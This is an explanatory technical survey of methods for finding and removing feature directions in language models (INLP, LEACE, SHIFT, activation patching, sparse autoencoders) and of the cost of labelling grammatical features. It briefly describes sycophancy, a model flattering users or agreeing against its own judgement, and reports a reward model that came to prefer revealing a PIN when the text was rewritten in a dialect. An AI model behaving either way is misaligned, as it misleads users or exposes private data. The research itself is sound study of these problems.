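A probe identified the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the harm caused by removal. When the researchers instead hid the words from BERT, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

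The first row is the weakest evidence, even though its result looks the most dramatic. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage. As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had evidently removed other information along with the relations.

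When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to hide the tags, while INLP removed 360. Most of what INLP removed therefore did not need to be removed, and some of the damage it caused may have been unrelated to grammar.

Belrose and colleagues then tested LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models that predict what comes next in a text. Erasing part-of-speech information at only one layer wouldn't be a fair test, because later layers could recover it from the surrounding words. They therefore applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the activations produced by the earlier edits, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. The models predicted text much worse after this than after removing the same number of random directions, which is good evidence that the models rely on part-of-speech information in linear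 form.

The labels for this experiment came from spaCy, a software library that automatically tags each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Nobody had to annotate the text, so the supply of labels was practically unlimited. LEACE erased the parts of speech as spaCy tags them, including any mistakes the tagger makes regularly. The approach depends on a good tagger, and good part-of-speech taggers exist because people annotated large collections of text by hand to train them.

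### When removal gives a false alarm

Amnesic probing assumes that if a model gets worse after a feature is removed, it was using that feature. Kumar and colleagues tested this assumption on classifiers that they knew did not use the unwanted feature. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The unwanted feature was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which a program can label by searching for those words. To get a classifier that ignores negation, they trained it only on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them.

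Removing negation from such a classifier should change nothing. But when negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the examples given to INLP, enough rounds reduced the classifier to random guessing. Anyone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied heavily on negation. The cause is the slanted probe described earlier, whose direction here includes evidence of contradiction. Comparison with random directions doesn't catch this error, because random directions are unlikely to contain information the task needs.

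Stopping INLP early can be worse than continuing. In another test, the classifier had to identify sentences containing a number word, and the unwanted feature, length, went together with number words in 80% of the examples. Users of INLP often stop when accuracy on the main task begins to fall. At that point, adding or removing the length cue changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

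Kumar and colleagues propose a score for such cases. It looks only at the groups that break the correlation and compares the classifier with a clean one:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on those groups) / (clean classifier's accuracy on those groups)|

If the clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the edited one 60%, the score is 0.25. Computing the score requires examples labelled for both the task and the feature, including some from the rare groups. As a sanity check, they also suggest applying any removal method to a classifier that ignores the feature and confirming that the classifier still ignores it afterwards. They recommend contrast pairs as an alternative to probes, but note that the pairs must be varied enough to cover all aspects of the feature.

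### Swapping a feature between two inputs

With such pairs, one can also exchange the feature and leave the rest of the activation in place. This is a form of activation patching. Take the sentences "but her favorite color is" (A) and "but his favorite color is" (B), and run the model on both up to some layer. Then replace B's component along the direction p with A's:

h_patched = h_B − (p·h_B)p + (p·h_A)p

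The remaining layers then run on the patched activation. If p carries everything the model uses about gender at this layer, the output should match the output for A, so "pink" should become about as likely as it was after "her". If gender can be read from p but the model doesn't use p, the output should stay as it was for B. Unlike removal, the swap gives the model a value that it would have computed for some input.

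A swap can succeed because the direction carries information about more than gender. In the extreme case, swapping the whole activation always succeeds, so success alone doesn't show that a direction isolates gender. One control is to apply the same direction to pairs that differ in something unrelated, such as political party, where a gender direction should have no effect. Swaps can also fail when the direction is right. If the two sentences differ in more than gender, even a perfect gender direction will fail to turn one output into the other, so the success rate is only a lower bound on how well the direction captures gender.

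Fabien Roger ran these tests in 2022 on GPT-J, an open language model with 28 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. His training sentences followed patterns such as "She took" or "He took", where the model should predict "her" or "his" next. He estimated directions at five layers and tested them on harder sentences, such as the one about favourite colours, and on French sentences.

Ordinary probes failed, with directions that did almost as badly as the difference between the vectors that GPT-J's output step uses for "she" and "he". This is probably because a direction that is good for detecting a feature isn't necessarily good for editing it. In the two-number example, a swap along the LDA direction would transfer only 61% of the feature's shift and would push the unrelated second entry off by 0.49. RLACE did much better. It was the only one of these existing methods that also worked on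 the harder sentences, and it worked to some extent in French, although all its training data were in English.

Roger then made success at patching the objective itself. His method, causal direction extraction, uses gradient descent to find the unit vector d that minimises

Σ over pairs of [KL(N(A) ‖ N_d(A,B)) + KL(N_d(A,B) ‖ N(A))]

N(A) is the model's distribution over next words for sentence A, and N_d(A,B) is the distribution after the swap along d. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. The method doesn't use a probe, so it has nothing to optimise if the model ignores the feature. On gender, the result was slightly better than RLACE's and took about 15 minutes to compute, while RLACE took hours.

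Because the method trains on patching, doing well at patching is weak evidence in its favour. Roger therefore also tested ablation. He projected each direction out and added back its median value, since a value of zero might produce unusual activations. His direction again did best on gender. At the one layer where he reports this comparison, ablating it also harmed performance on the unrelated politics and facts tests slightly less than ablating RLACE's direction did.

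The direction for the political concept worked poorly and had side effects on the gender tests. Roger wrote sentences such as "A state which is Republican is said to be", which the model should continue with "red", but only a third as many as for gender. He suggests that there may have been too little data, that the data may have been too noisy, or that GPT-J may have no clear direction for the concept. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. For a difference of means, cutting the examples to a third would lower a cosine of 0.90 to about 0.77, a moderate loss. A method that adjusts 4,096 numbers to fit a few templates may lose more accuracy. Finding out would take more political sentences, which are harder to write than sentences with "he" and "she" because few phrases change only the party.

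Roger later added a note that he had become less enthusiastic. When he built pairs automatically, by swapping pronouns and names in ordinary web text, causal direction extraction worked much less well, while ablation along the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce GPT-J's bias on gender-bias benchmarks. The earlier tests had shown that the model used the direction to predict the next pronoun or colour, but the model's stereotypes evidently depended on more than this direction.

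## Why grammatical and other subtle features are hard to label

When Roger's direction for American politics failed, he couldn't tell whether he had written too few sentences or GPT-J had no clear direction for the topic. Researchers can largely rule out a missing direction for basic grammar, because simple probes can detect basic grammatical features in language models almost perfectly. So the main obstacle to correcting a grammatical bias is the shortage of labelled sentences.

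### What models represent about grammar

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, looked for the tense and aspect of English verbs in the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Tense places an event in the past, present or future. Aspect distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving", "she has driven" and "she has been driving". The three tenses and four aspects combine into twelve forms. The researchers scored their probes by F1, which reaches 1 only when a probe finds every example of a class and has no false positives. The best probes scored 1.0 for tense, 0.98 for aspect and 0.92 to 0.93 for the twelve combinations. The directions for tense and aspect were also close to perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.05 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen.

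They then steered the models along these directions and counted how often the output was a proper sentence with the intended tense or aspect. When the prompt asked for any sentence at all, steering tense worked in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen, while steering aspect worked in 66% and 51%. Steering worked less often when the prompt contained worked examples that favoured another form, such as when the model had to repeat a sentence word for word. The best result on these tasks was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models.

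Steering also had side effects. On average, fewer than half of the attempts changed the intended property without changing the other. In one case, steering Llama towards the present tense changed the topic of the text from a sunset over the ocean to a 25-year-old vegetarian. Some of this may be due to the estimator Klerings and colleagues used, a variant of LDA, which favours directions that are good for detection.

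In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) extended the search to 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two models and, for each language, picked out the 32 features that most influenced a probe for a grammatical concept such as gender, number or tense. Many of these features recurred across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that at least two languages shared cut the probes' average performance to 61%, close to guessing, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%.

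This experiment measured damage to probes, so it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the features. A second experiment provides some evidence that it does. When the researchers set a single feature to an extreme value during translation, the translation's tense, number or gender often changed, while other grammatical properties rarely did.

The features weren't fully separate, though. On average, two grammatical values shared 13.9% of their features, but masculine and singular shared 40.6%, partly because many words, such as the French "il", express both. An edit that removed masculine gender would probably damage singular number too. This overlap limits how precisely an edit can target grammar, but a developer with good labelled sentences would still have a usable direction to start from.

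### Where the tense labels came from

Klerings and colleagues needed sentences that each contained one verb in one unambiguous form. They considered two annotation schemes, which didn't quite cover tense and aspect as they needed, and a tagging tool that depended on outdated software. They chose PropBank, which adds information about verbs to the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked. The Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in 1993, contains more than 4.5 million words of American English.

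The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to discard any sentence with more than one verb, which left 692 sentences from this large resource. They call the filter reasonably effective but not perfectly precise. Most of the remaining sentences had simple aspect, and some categories had fewer than ten examples. The researchers filled the gaps by asking GPT-4o for batches of 100 varied sentences in a given form, which brought the total to 1,543. They then trimmed the common classes, leaving 348 examples per tense and 261 per aspect.

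GPT-4o therefore wrote more than half of the 1,543 sentences. Its sentences were in the rare categories, while the common ones consisted largely of newspaper text. A direction for a rare form could also encode the difference between GPT-4o's prose and a newspaper's, much as the length direction in the earlier example also encoded explanation. The probes stayed accurate on 281 test sentences from another source, so they can't have relied mainly on who wrote the text, though they could still have relied on it to a lesser degree.

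English tense is about as well documented as a grammatical feature gets. Labels for less familiar constructions are harder to obtain, for several reasons.

### Trained annotators

At the start of the Penn Treebank project, Marcus and colleagues measured how quickly people can label parts of speech. The four annotators had graduate training in linguistics and practised for 21 hours first. They took 44 minutes to label 1,000 words of plain text, and pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of the words on average. When they corrected the output of an automatic tagger instead, the time fell to 20 minutes and the disagreement to 4.1%.

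Marking how the words in a sentence depend on one another takes longer than tagging their parts of speech. For *An Arabic Dependency Treebank in the Travel Domain* (2019), an annotator corrected automatic analyses at 398 words an hour, compared with about 3,000 for the Penn tags. A second annotator agreed on 98.7% of the parts of speech, but on only 89.7% of the links between words when the type of link also had to match.

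Annotators also need training and detailed rules. The six students who annotated *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) first trained for about eight weeks. In *Fill it up* (2016), annotators received only 30 minutes of training, and agreement between pairs was mostly between 70% and 90%. *Annotating predicate argument structure*, an account of a later phase of the Penn Treebank, reports that a significant part of the staff spent ten hours a week for about eight months writing the style book.

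Labelling grammatical features doesn't cost much. Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) built the treebanks in *AfriSUD* for nine African languages, with two annotators and a coordinator for each language. They paid each annotator $750 and produced 9,564 sentences, so the annotators' pay came to about $1.40 per sentence. At that rate, 500 examples with a feature and 500 without it would cost $1,400, plus coordination, which a company that trains language models can afford. Finding annotators may be harder than paying them, since fewer than 15 of the 186 languages in Universal Dependencies, the main international collection of treebanks, are African or based on African languages.

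Common features also need few sentences. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) trained linear probes on a multilingual version of BERT with 800 sentences per language. In seven languages, the best probes predicted between 35 and 89 grammatical labels at once, with overall F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.97. Every word has a part of speech and many have a number, case or tense, so 800 sentences supplied between 8,000 and 24,000 labelled words. For features like these, expert labelling is limited mainly by its cost, which is fairly low.

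### Rare constructions

Collecting examples takes much longer when a construction occurs only once in 1,000 sentences. Finding 500 examples would mean reading 500,000 sentences, or 10 million words at 20 words per sentence. Marcus and colleagues report that experienced annotators could proofread parsed text at about 4,000 words an hour, though at that speed they could catch only gross errors. At the same rate, the search would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

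A parser can do most of the searching. Suppose it flags 80% of the true cases and, by mistake, 0.5% of all other sentences. To find 500 true cases, it has to process 625,000 sentences, and it will also flag about 3,100 wrong ones. People then need to read about 3,600 sentences, which takes 18 hours at the same speed. So rarity, too, mainly adds work, as long as a parser for the construction exists.

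The parser also affects which examples are in the set. The 20% it misses are likely to be unusual, for instance because several words separate the parts of the construction. A direction estimated from the other 80% may not respond to them, and if the test examples came from the same parser, nobody will notice the failure.

Combining labels also makes examples rare. Shapiro and colleagues point out that a single label for "third-person plural masculine past-tense verb" would leave few training examples per class, so they had their probes predict each property separately. This works for estimating a past-tense direction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether removing tense damages a particular combination, such as "she will have been driving".

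### Sentences with no single right label

Marcus and colleagues let their annotators give a word two tags if they were unsure or if the text was ambiguous. A recurring pair was "adjective or past participle", which matters for labelling passives. "The shop was closed" is passive if it means that somebody closed the shop, but it may only mean that the shop wasn't open, and even an expert can't tell which is meant if the context doesn't show it.

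Other disagreements have simpler causes. In the Penn experiment, one text contained many instances of a symbol standing for formulas, and the guidelines didn't say how to tag it. Without that text, disagreement fell from 4.1% to 3.5%. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* lists words in the finished treebank whose tags are plainly wrong. Better guidelines and a second check can fix such errors.

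Agreement tends to fall as labels become more detailed. In *A Second Wave of UD Hebrew Treebanking and Cross-Domain Parsing* (2022), agreement was lowest for grammatical features such as gender, number and tense, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.909, partly because annotators had to match on all of them at once. In Buzaaba and colleagues' work, two Kinyarwanda annotators chose the same part of speech for 89.6% of words, but the same grammatical link between words and the same type of link for only 76.0%. In Kinyarwanda, *gukora* can be the verb "to do" or a noun for the act of doing. The annotation scheme also has a catch-all label for words that don't clearly belong to either of two main categories, and in one of the nine languages studied, that label covered almost 19% of words.

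A short calculation shows which labelling errors matter most. Suppose a share a of the examples marked "passive" are really active, a share b of those marked "active" are really passive, and the errors are random. Each group's mean then contains a bit of the other's, and the difference of means changes from r to

r' = (1 − a − b) r

Random labelling errors shorten the vector but don't change its direction, so they only increase the number of examples needed. If a and b are the fractions of wrong labels on the two sides, reaching the same accuracy as with perfect labels takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples, or 1.56 times as many if 10% of the labels on each side are wrong.

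Systematic labelling errors skew the estimated direction. If annotators count every sentence like "The shop was closed" as passive, the direction will partly encode states. Dropping ambiguous sentences, as Klerings and colleagues did, avoids the problem during estimation, but leaves the edit's effect on such sentences unknown. Spending more on annotation can't produce a correct label where the language itself leaves the label open.

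### Changing the grammar and nothing else

Contrast pairs avoid the search for rare examples, because someone can write the missing half. But a change of grammar usually changes other things:

| Sentence | Voice | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the plan | active | 5 |
| The plan was approved by the committee | passive | 7 |
| The plan was approved | passive | 4 |

The longer passive ("The plan was approved by the committee") adds "was" and "by", and the shorter one ("The plan was approved") leaves out who approved the plan. Using two short passives for every long one makes their average length equal to that of the active sentences, but "was" still appears only in the passive examples. Active sentences such as "The committee was approving the plan" also contain "was", but they describe an action in progress, so the passive examples then need sentences like "The plan was being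 approved". With enough care the word and length differences can cancel out, but each correction requires more sentences, so the limit is again the effort involved.

Differences in meaning are a more fundamental problem. "She drove her car" and "She will drive her car" can't describe the same event. Pairs that differ in tense normally differ in time as well, so the resulting direction may encode when something happens rather than the form of the verb. Contrast pairs are limited in principle here, because editing the tense alone can't separate the two. Separating them requires sentences in which the verb's tense doesn't match the time it refers to. Klerings and colleagues mention "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", which has a present-tense verb but refers to the future. Like the male nurses missing from the biographies, such sentences help separate two features that usually occur together, and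 they are similarly scarce.

Linguists already have large collections of minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Two of them, BLiMP and its multilingual successor MultiBLiMP, test whether a model gives an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one. A typical pair is "The parents were late" and "The parents was late". A difference of means over such pairs gives a direction for grammatical errors rather than grammatical number.

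If the set also contains "The parent was late" and "The parent were late", one can regroup the sentences by verb. Half of the sentences in each group are then ungrammatical, so the errors cancel and the difference in the verb's number remains. The direction would still depend partly on sentences that few people write. Brinkmann and colleagues used pairs in which both halves are grammatical. "The parents near the cars" should continue with "were", and "The parent near the cars" with "was". The two phrases differ by a single letter, and the difference in meaning is whether there is one parent or several, which is what grammatical number expresses.

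### A bias against a dialect

Sometimes the bias itself concerns grammar. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models treat it worse than what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts from a benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. One set of rules, called VALUE, changes the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another set changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

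All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. On the PIN question, one model switched from preferring the answer that refused to help to preferring the one that revealed the number. When scoring the same answer in both varieties, every model favoured the mainstream version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

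The result differed on 2,365 pairs in which the AAL text came from tweets, other online sources and transcribed speech, and people had written the mainstream version. On these pairs, 11 of the 17 models scored the AAL version higher, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. The two kinds of labelled pairs therefore suggest opposite biases for most of the models.

The rewriting rules may be partly responsible. Three AAL speakers judged samples of VALUE's changes, and for each rule the majority accepted at least 91.4% of them. If a text has five such changes and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are acceptable could be as low as 64%. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated texts with the respelling rules applied 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The reward models may therefore have penalised odd text as well as AAL. The natural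 pairs are also imperfect, because Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt, and it is unclear how that affects a reward model.

A dialect direction estimated from the rule-based pairs could turn out to be a direction for garbled text. Projecting it out would make the reward model more tolerant of mistakes and might leave the bias against real AAL in place. One control would be to alter mainstream sentences to a similar degree, without making them more like AAL, and check whether their scores fall as much. AAL speakers could also remove unnatural sentences before the direction is estimated. Both remedies are possible but would cost money.

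Labels can't determine how a model should treat African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour answers in mainstream English even when the prompt is in AAL. They want to ask AAL speakers whether a chatbot should reply in AAL instead.

### Sentence patterns tied to topics

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies a bias that links grammar to subject matter. A model should answer "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" In the paper's example, a model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

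To create the bias under controlled conditions, the researchers trained versions of the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. For every pattern, they wrote two sentences, had Claude Sonnet write the rest, and checked and adjusted the results by hand. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, answered 94% of questions correctly when they used the usual pattern for their kind of fact, but 40% when they used a pattern from another kind.

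This drop is less serious than it looks, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, such as "has a fundamental association with", so that no word would give away the topic. That left the grammatical pattern as the main clue to whether a question was about a country or, say, a music genre, and a model could hardly avoid relying on it. Grammar alone also didn't produce the answers, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when random words filled the usual pattern.

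Tests on models without this special training are more relevant to real biases, and their results are mixed. On one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% with familiar patterns and synonyms, but 48% with patterns from other tasks. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases.

The patterns are easy to label, because an automatic tagger supplies the parts of speech. Writing sensible sentences that combine a pattern with an unusual topic is harder. Projection is also a poor fit for this bias, because the unwanted element is the association between patterns and topics, and there are many patterns. Removing them all would take away grammar that the model needs, as the damage in the amnesic probing experiments suggests. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each topic in the training data.

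### Language models as annotators

If a language model could label grammar reliably, most of the cost would disappear. Buzaaba and colleagues tested this on their nine languages by asking several models to label each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of link:

| Source of the labels | Part of speech | Link and its type |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people (four languages) | 82.0–97.0% | 76.0–94.7% |
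| Stanza, a parser trained on the new treebanks | 88.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, five examples in the prompt | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.2, five examples in the prompt | 83.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, no examples | 80.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 76.4% | 16.5% |

The first row shows agreement between annotators, and the others show accuracy against the final labels. Given five examples, the best language model came close to the trained parser on parts of speech but scored 18 points lower on links.

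Gemini's errors were concentrated in certain constructions. Without examples, it got no labels right for possessives or for serial verbs, in which several verbs combine without a conjunction. It found the correct link in 65% of the possessives and 46% of the serial verbs, but used broader labels, such as "object". This partly just reflects that it didn't know the annotation scheme. Five examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on possessives to only 7.5%, but they were chosen at random and may not have included any possessives. Chains of auxiliary verbs caused a deeper problem, because Gemini attached only 39% of these links to the correct word.

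Such labels would be useless for estimating a possessive direction, and they would mix possessives into the direction for objects. The models would probably do better in English than in these languages, and newer models may have improved. A developer can check how well a model labels a particular construction by comparing a few hundred of its labels with an expert's.

A small hand-labelled set can also train a specialised tool. Stanza, trained on 70% of each treebank (about 300 to 1,000 sentences per language), still labelled links better than any of the language models. It can then label any amount of text, though its systematic errors will carry over into the feature direction.

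### When the text doesn't contain the label

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, is at least as hard to label as grammatical features. Suppose a user calls their own business plan excellent, and the model agrees. The reply is sycophantic if the model would have judged the plan less favourably without the user's remark. The wording may be exactly the same either way, so no amount of expertise would let someone reliably label a single reply by reading it.

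Running the model twice, once with the user's opinion and once without, and comparing the verdicts gets around this. A program can make the comparison for questions with a known answer, much as it can insert a suggested answer into a prompt. For a business plan, a person has to decide whether two long replies differ in their verdict or only in tone. Replies also vary from run to run, so each version has to be run several times. The human judgement and repeated runs make these labels expensive.

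The other obstacles also apply to flattery, in a different form. Only an expert who checks a mathematical proof can tell whether praise for it is deserved. There is no sharp line between encouragement and flattery, so some cases have no clear label. Deleting the flattery from a reply usually makes it shorter and less warm, so a contrast pair would differ in length and warmth as well as flattery.

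Sycophancy is also hard to label because the people who rate replies may themselves enjoy agreement and praise. This is much less of a problem for grammar, since annotators who label passives have no stake in the answer. A majority vote was a reasonable standard for whether lists improve an answer, but it's a weaker one for sycophancy because the raters' own taste may have helped to create the bias.

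### Three uses for labels

Labels are needed to estimate a direction, to choose the strength of the edit, and to check the result. Klerings and colleagues used labelled sentences for all three. After estimating the directions, they tried at least 15 steering strengths at every layer on the open-ended task and kept the best combination. Llama needed strengths of 5 to 25 and Qwen 100 to 250, so a setting that suited one model would not have suited the other. They then ran their probes on the steered sentences to decide whether they had the intended tense.

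The probes and the directions came from the same labelled sentences, so a flaw in the labels could affect both. If a probe had partly learned to treat GPT-4o's style as a sign of a rare tense, a steered sentence in that style might have counted as a success. Choosing the steering strength on the same prompts used to measure success also inflates the result. With 83 prompts, a success rate of 66% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best result among several hundred combinations will be partly due to luck. Using a separate set of labelled examples for each task avoids both problems but requires more examples.

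Projection has no strength to tune, but somebody still has to choose the layers, and on the face photographs, projection helped or harmed the worst-off group depending on which layers were chosen. Checking the edited model can take as many examples as estimating the direction. If the model gets 80% right on 50 examples from a group, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 500 examples, it's 3.5 points. When the group is rare, finding those examples means another long search.

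A method that finds directions without labels would therefore save only part of the work. People would still need examples with a known value of the feature to choose the settings and to check whether the edit has removed the bias. The labelling budget may limit how many examples they use for this check, but they always need some.

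## Finding a direction with few or no labels

Every estimate described so far started from examples that a person or a program had sorted by the feature. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder on activations from unlabelled text, obtain thousands of candidate directions, and then work out what each one represents.

The autoencoder approximates an activation x by a sum:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

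The unit vectors v, which form the dictionary, and the offset b are the same for all inputs. Each coefficient f(x) measures how strongly its direction is present in x, and ε(x) is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training shrinks ε(x) but also penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues trained such dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many directions as an activation has entries, and ε(x) still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

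A dictionary feature, meaning one of these directions with its coefficient, doesn't have to match any property that a person would name, but many seem to. Crowd workers found dictionary features significantly easier to interpret than single neurons.

### SHIFT on the nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues used their dictionaries to repair the classifier that they had trained on male professors and female nurses. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

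1. Rank the dictionary features by their effect on the classifier's performance on its own training data.
2. Have a person inspect the top features and judge which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the coefficients of the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

For the ranking, let m be −log(probability given to the correct profession). The effect of feature i on a biography x is then

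m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

A large positive value means the classifier does worse without the feature. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect from the slope of m at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

This left 67 features. For each one, a researcher looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the words it made more or less likely. Without needing any biographies labelled by gender, the researcher judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

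| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

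A gender accuracy of about 50% is ideal here because half of the people in each profession are women. Retraining used the same data that had caused the bias, so it could have brought the bias back if the ablation had left enough information about gender. But the ablation evidently left profession as the main cue.

Choosing features by human judgement matched choosing them with labels on overall accuracy and did 13 points better on the worst group. The human judgements depended on the dictionary because almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so nobody could have picked out the irrelevant neurons by inspection.

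### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reports that deleting the gendered words is a much simpler fix. The post first splits the 55 features by location. Ten come from the embedding layer, where the model turns each word or word fragment into a vector before combining it with its neighbours, so they can respond only to individual words such as "she".

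| Removed | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |

For the last two rows, the post's author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. This matched SHIFT with retraining on layer 1, but not on layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their classifier. Someone with only the biased biographies couldn't have compared the layers on balanced data, so the 93.7% may be somewhat optimistic. Still, deletion recovered most of the lost accuracy on both layers and needed no autoencoder. Nurses and professors may also be an easy case, since De-Arteaga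 and colleagues found that large gender gaps remained in some occupations after a similar deletion.

The post concludes that the biographies are too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A commenter who accepts the result worries that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter calls the evidence against this possibility very weak.

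The same commenter points out that one advantage of SHIFT is that it can expose a correlation nobody has noticed. People would delete gendered words from the text only if they already suspected that gender was a problem. If most of the professors in a training set had lived in Boston, few people would think to delete "Boston", but a Boston feature could appear near the top of SHIFT's ranking.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that the embedding features aren't essential. They replaced the autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M with a single autoencoder of a newer type at layer 4. Switching off its gender-related features raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the original collection. But a layer-4 feature can still respond mainly to the word "she", so this result doesn't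 rule out the commenter's explanation. A better test would use a bias that deletion can't fix.

### When there is no word to delete

Deleting "was" and "by" from "The plan was approved by the committee" leaves "The plan approved the committee", an active sentence with the roles reversed. So removing features inside the model could help with grammatical biases in a way that deleting words can't.

None of the SHIFT experiments corrected a grammatical bias, but Marks and colleagues looked for grammatical features in Pythia-70M. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. They traced how the model chooses the verb, using a set of 86 dictionary features and error terms that accounted for 21% of its performance on the task. Some of the features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, some marked where the clause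 about the managers begins or ends, and others favoured singular or plural verbs. Like the features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, these track grammar and not only particular words.

Marks and colleagues found these features with pairs of contrasting examples, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. SHIFT wouldn't need such pairs, because it ranks features by their effect on the model's output. If a reward model scored passive sentences lower, a feature for the passive voice should appear in the ranking, as long as the dictionary contains one.

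A rare construction may not have its own direction in the dictionary. If a feature shifts activations by δ in a share p of cases, adding its direction to the dictionary lowers the average squared error by at most pδ². This limit is 100 times smaller for a construction that appears in one case out of 1,000 than for an equally strong one that appears in one out of ten. The dictionary has a fixed size, so the rare construction is more likely to end up in ε(x) or to share a direction with something else. More unlabelled text doesn't change this, because the construction's share stays the same. A larger dictionary, or one trained on text chosen for the construction, might help, but choosing that text would again require a parser or a linguist.

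### Working back from the output

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) derive a direction from the model's weights, without a dictionary or labelled examples. Their method, observable propagation, starts from a contrast between possible outputs, such as "she" versus "he".

A language model's last step gives every possible next word a score. Suppose that these scores are Wx, where x is the activation and W a matrix of weights. Let n be a vector with 1 in the position for "she", −1 in the position for "he" and 0 elsewhere. The difference between the two scores is

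nᵀWx = (Wᵀn)ᵀx

so Wᵀn is the direction in activation space that decides between the two words. For example, if the score of "she" is 2x₁ + x₂ and that of "he" is x₁ − x₂, the difference is x₁ + 2x₂ and the direction is (1, 2).

The method gets a direction for an earlier layer by repeating the multiplication with that layer's weights. To make this possible, it simplifies the model by treating attention, which determines which words the model draws information from, as fixed and by replacing other nonlinear steps with their slope at a chosen point.

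Dunefsky and Cohan tested the directions on GPT-Neo-1.3B by measuring how much of the variation in the model's output each one explained. For pronouns, observable propagation explained 94.5%. Linear regression needed 60 labelled prompts to do as well, and the difference of means from 60 prompts explained 89.9%. For the party of American politicians, observable propagation explained 42.7%, regression on 60 names 29.5%, and the difference of means 6%. The comparison somewhat favours observable propagation, because the researchers derived its directions from the same output contrasts they used to score all three methods.

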